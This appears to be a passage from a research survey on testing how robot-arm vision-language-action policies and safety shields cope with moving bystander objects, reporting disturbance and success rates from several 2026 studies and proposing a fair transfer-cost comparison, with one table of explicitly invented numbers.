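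The most detailed test of changed movement is *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026), which used a robot arm and π<sub>0.5</sub>, a vision-language-action policy. Such a policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm has a task such as picking up a dish while another object stands or moves nearby. Agarwal and Raghunathan call this object a hazard, but it is a bystander in the sense used here because the arm can knock it over and the task does not involve it.

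They kept the policy frozen and gave the object six kinds of movement, at 50 millimeters per second whenever it moved. They also tested three shields, programs that alter the arm's movements to keep it away from the object. AEGIS, an earlier shield, locates the object once at the start, while the researchers' own shield follows the object as it moves. OSCBF, another earlier shield, disturbed the object in 49% of episodes on average, compared with 36% for AEGIS and 27% for the tracking shield. The table below omits OSCBF. It gives the percentage of simulated episodes in which the arm disturbed the object, and then the percentage in which it completed its task.

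| Movement of the object | No shield | AEGIS | Tracking shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83 / 54 | 23 / 63 | 21 / 60 |
| Moves 50 mm away and stops | 73 / 56 | 42 / 58 | 25 / 55 |
| Moves 150 mm away and stops | 53 / 65 | 40 / 54 | 25 / 58 |
| Moves 300 mm away and stops | 46 / 68 | 29 / 63 | 22 / 65 |
| Moves back and forth over 300 mm | 60 / 69 | 42 / 63 | 37 / 63 |
| Circles at a radius of 25 mm | 79 / 66 | 38 / 75 | 34 / 67 |

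Without a shield, the arm disturbed the stationary object most often, and the farther an object moved away, the less often the arm disturbed it. The policy was the same throughout, so the decrease comes from objects leaving the arm's path. The researchers call these movements escapes, but the objects follow a fixed script and would move away even if the arm stayed still.

Both shields in the table disturbed the stationary object least often. AEGIS disturbed it in 23% of episodes and moving objects in 29% to 42%. AEGIS is like the robot that waits 0.5 meters from where it saw the gremlin. The tracking shield did better, but in 37% of episodes it still disturbed the object that moved back and forth. The circling object appeared in a partly different set of scenes, so its row is less comparable with the others.

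AEGIS also protects the object from a smaller part of the arm, so tracking alone does not explain the difference between the two shields. Agarwal and Raghunathan isolated the effect of tracking by changing how often their own shield updated the object's position. When the object moved 300 millimeters away, the disturbance rate was 23% to 25% with updates every 1 to 20 control steps and 30% with no updates. In another experiment, they placed the object 50 millimeters from where the shield had located it, and the shield lost 72% of its benefit.

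These figures count any displacement of more than 1 millimeter, even without contact. If only episodes in which the arm touched the object are counted, the average over the six movements was 54% without a shield and 13% with tracking. Agarwal and Raghunathan did not train π<sub>0.5</sub> to avoid the objects, and their shield did not learn either. The experiment therefore shows how much protection depends on movement, but not whether learned care would carry over to a different movement.

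Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) did test learned behavior in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method, FailBank, records what a shield would have done while the policy acts on its own, then fine-tunes the policy on selected corrections. After fine-tuning on corrections from a single task with static obstacles, π<sub>0.5</sub> raised its average success rate over ten such tasks from 66.0% to 74.5% and reduced the cost it caused by 36%. It ran without a shield in these tests, so what it had learned carried over to tasks in which it had received no corrections.

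However, all ten tasks used static obstacles, so these results do not show whether the update would still help with moving ones. FailBank also learns from a shield's corrections rather than from reward and cost.

None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 takes a policy trained by safe reinforcement learning and changes only how a bystander moves.

### How to test transfer fairly

*SPiDR* (2025), which concerns moving policies from simulation to real robots, supplies a useful notation. It writes the expected cost of a policy π under dynamics *p* as *C<sub>p</sub>*(π). Suppose π<sub>*i*</sub> is an agent trained among bystanders that follow model *i*, and π<sub>*j*</sub> is one trained among bystanders that follow model *j*. The excess cost of transfer is then

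$$\Delta C_{i\to j} = C_j(\pi_i) - C_j(\pi_j)$$

Both agents should be trained with the same algorithm, amount of training and cost limit. They are then frozen and tested among bystanders that follow model *j*. Subtracting their returns instead of their costs gives the difference in task performance.

The table uses invented numbers to show why both subtractions are necessary.

| Trained among | Tested among | Transferred agent, cost / return | Agent trained for the test, cost / return | Difference, cost / return |
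|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked objects | Pursuers | 60 / 12 | 55 / 12 | +5 / 0 |
| Parked objects | Retreating objects | 6 / 18 | 1 / 18 | +5 / 0 |
| Pursuers | Parked objects | 0 / 4 | 20 / 15 | −20 / −11 |

Suppose an agent trained among parked objects has a cost of 20 there. Among pursuers its cost triples to 60, but most of the increase reflects how hard pursuers are to avoid, since an agent trained among them has a cost of 55. Among retreating objects its cost falls to 6, which is not evidence of successful transfer because an agent trained there has a cost of only 1. In both new settings, its cost is 5 higher than that of the agent trained there.

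In the last row, the transferred agent has a lower cost than the agent trained for the test. This can easily happen with constrained methods, because an agent with a cost limit of 25 has no reason to reduce its cost much below that. The drop in return suggests that the agent trained among pursuers keeps so far from everything that it hardly does its task. *VLA-Stem* (2026) describes a similar problem with robot arms, where part of a relatively low collision rate came from attempts that failed before the arm had to deal with the moving obstacle.

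The subtraction can also mislead if the algorithm learns badly among pursuers, because π<sub>*j*</sub> will then have a high cost and make any transferred agent look good by comparison. For example, constrained methods have had great difficulty combining low cost with high return in the Button tasks. Researchers should therefore publish the original costs and returns along with the differences.

The number, size, placement and appearance of the bystanders should stay the same, and so should their speed as far as possible. Speed also determines whether the test is informative. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses obstacles that move more slowly than the robot's arm, so that a competent safety filter can avoid them, but fast enough that the filter has to update their position at every step.

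Five models of bystander movement (parked, circling, wandering, pursuing and retreating) give 25 combinations of training and test. Each algorithm needs training only once per model, because a frozen policy can be tested on all five without further training. Repeating each training run five times would produce 25 agents per algorithm. Using fewer runs would be risky, since in CRAX the uncertainty with three runs was about 40% of the average score in either direction.

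The same test applies to a transferred safety module if π<sub>*i*</sub> is a new policy that trains among bystanders from model *j* using a frozen module from model *i*. The experiment then also needs a policy that trains among the same bystanders without a module. If the two policies have the same cost and return, the module did not help.
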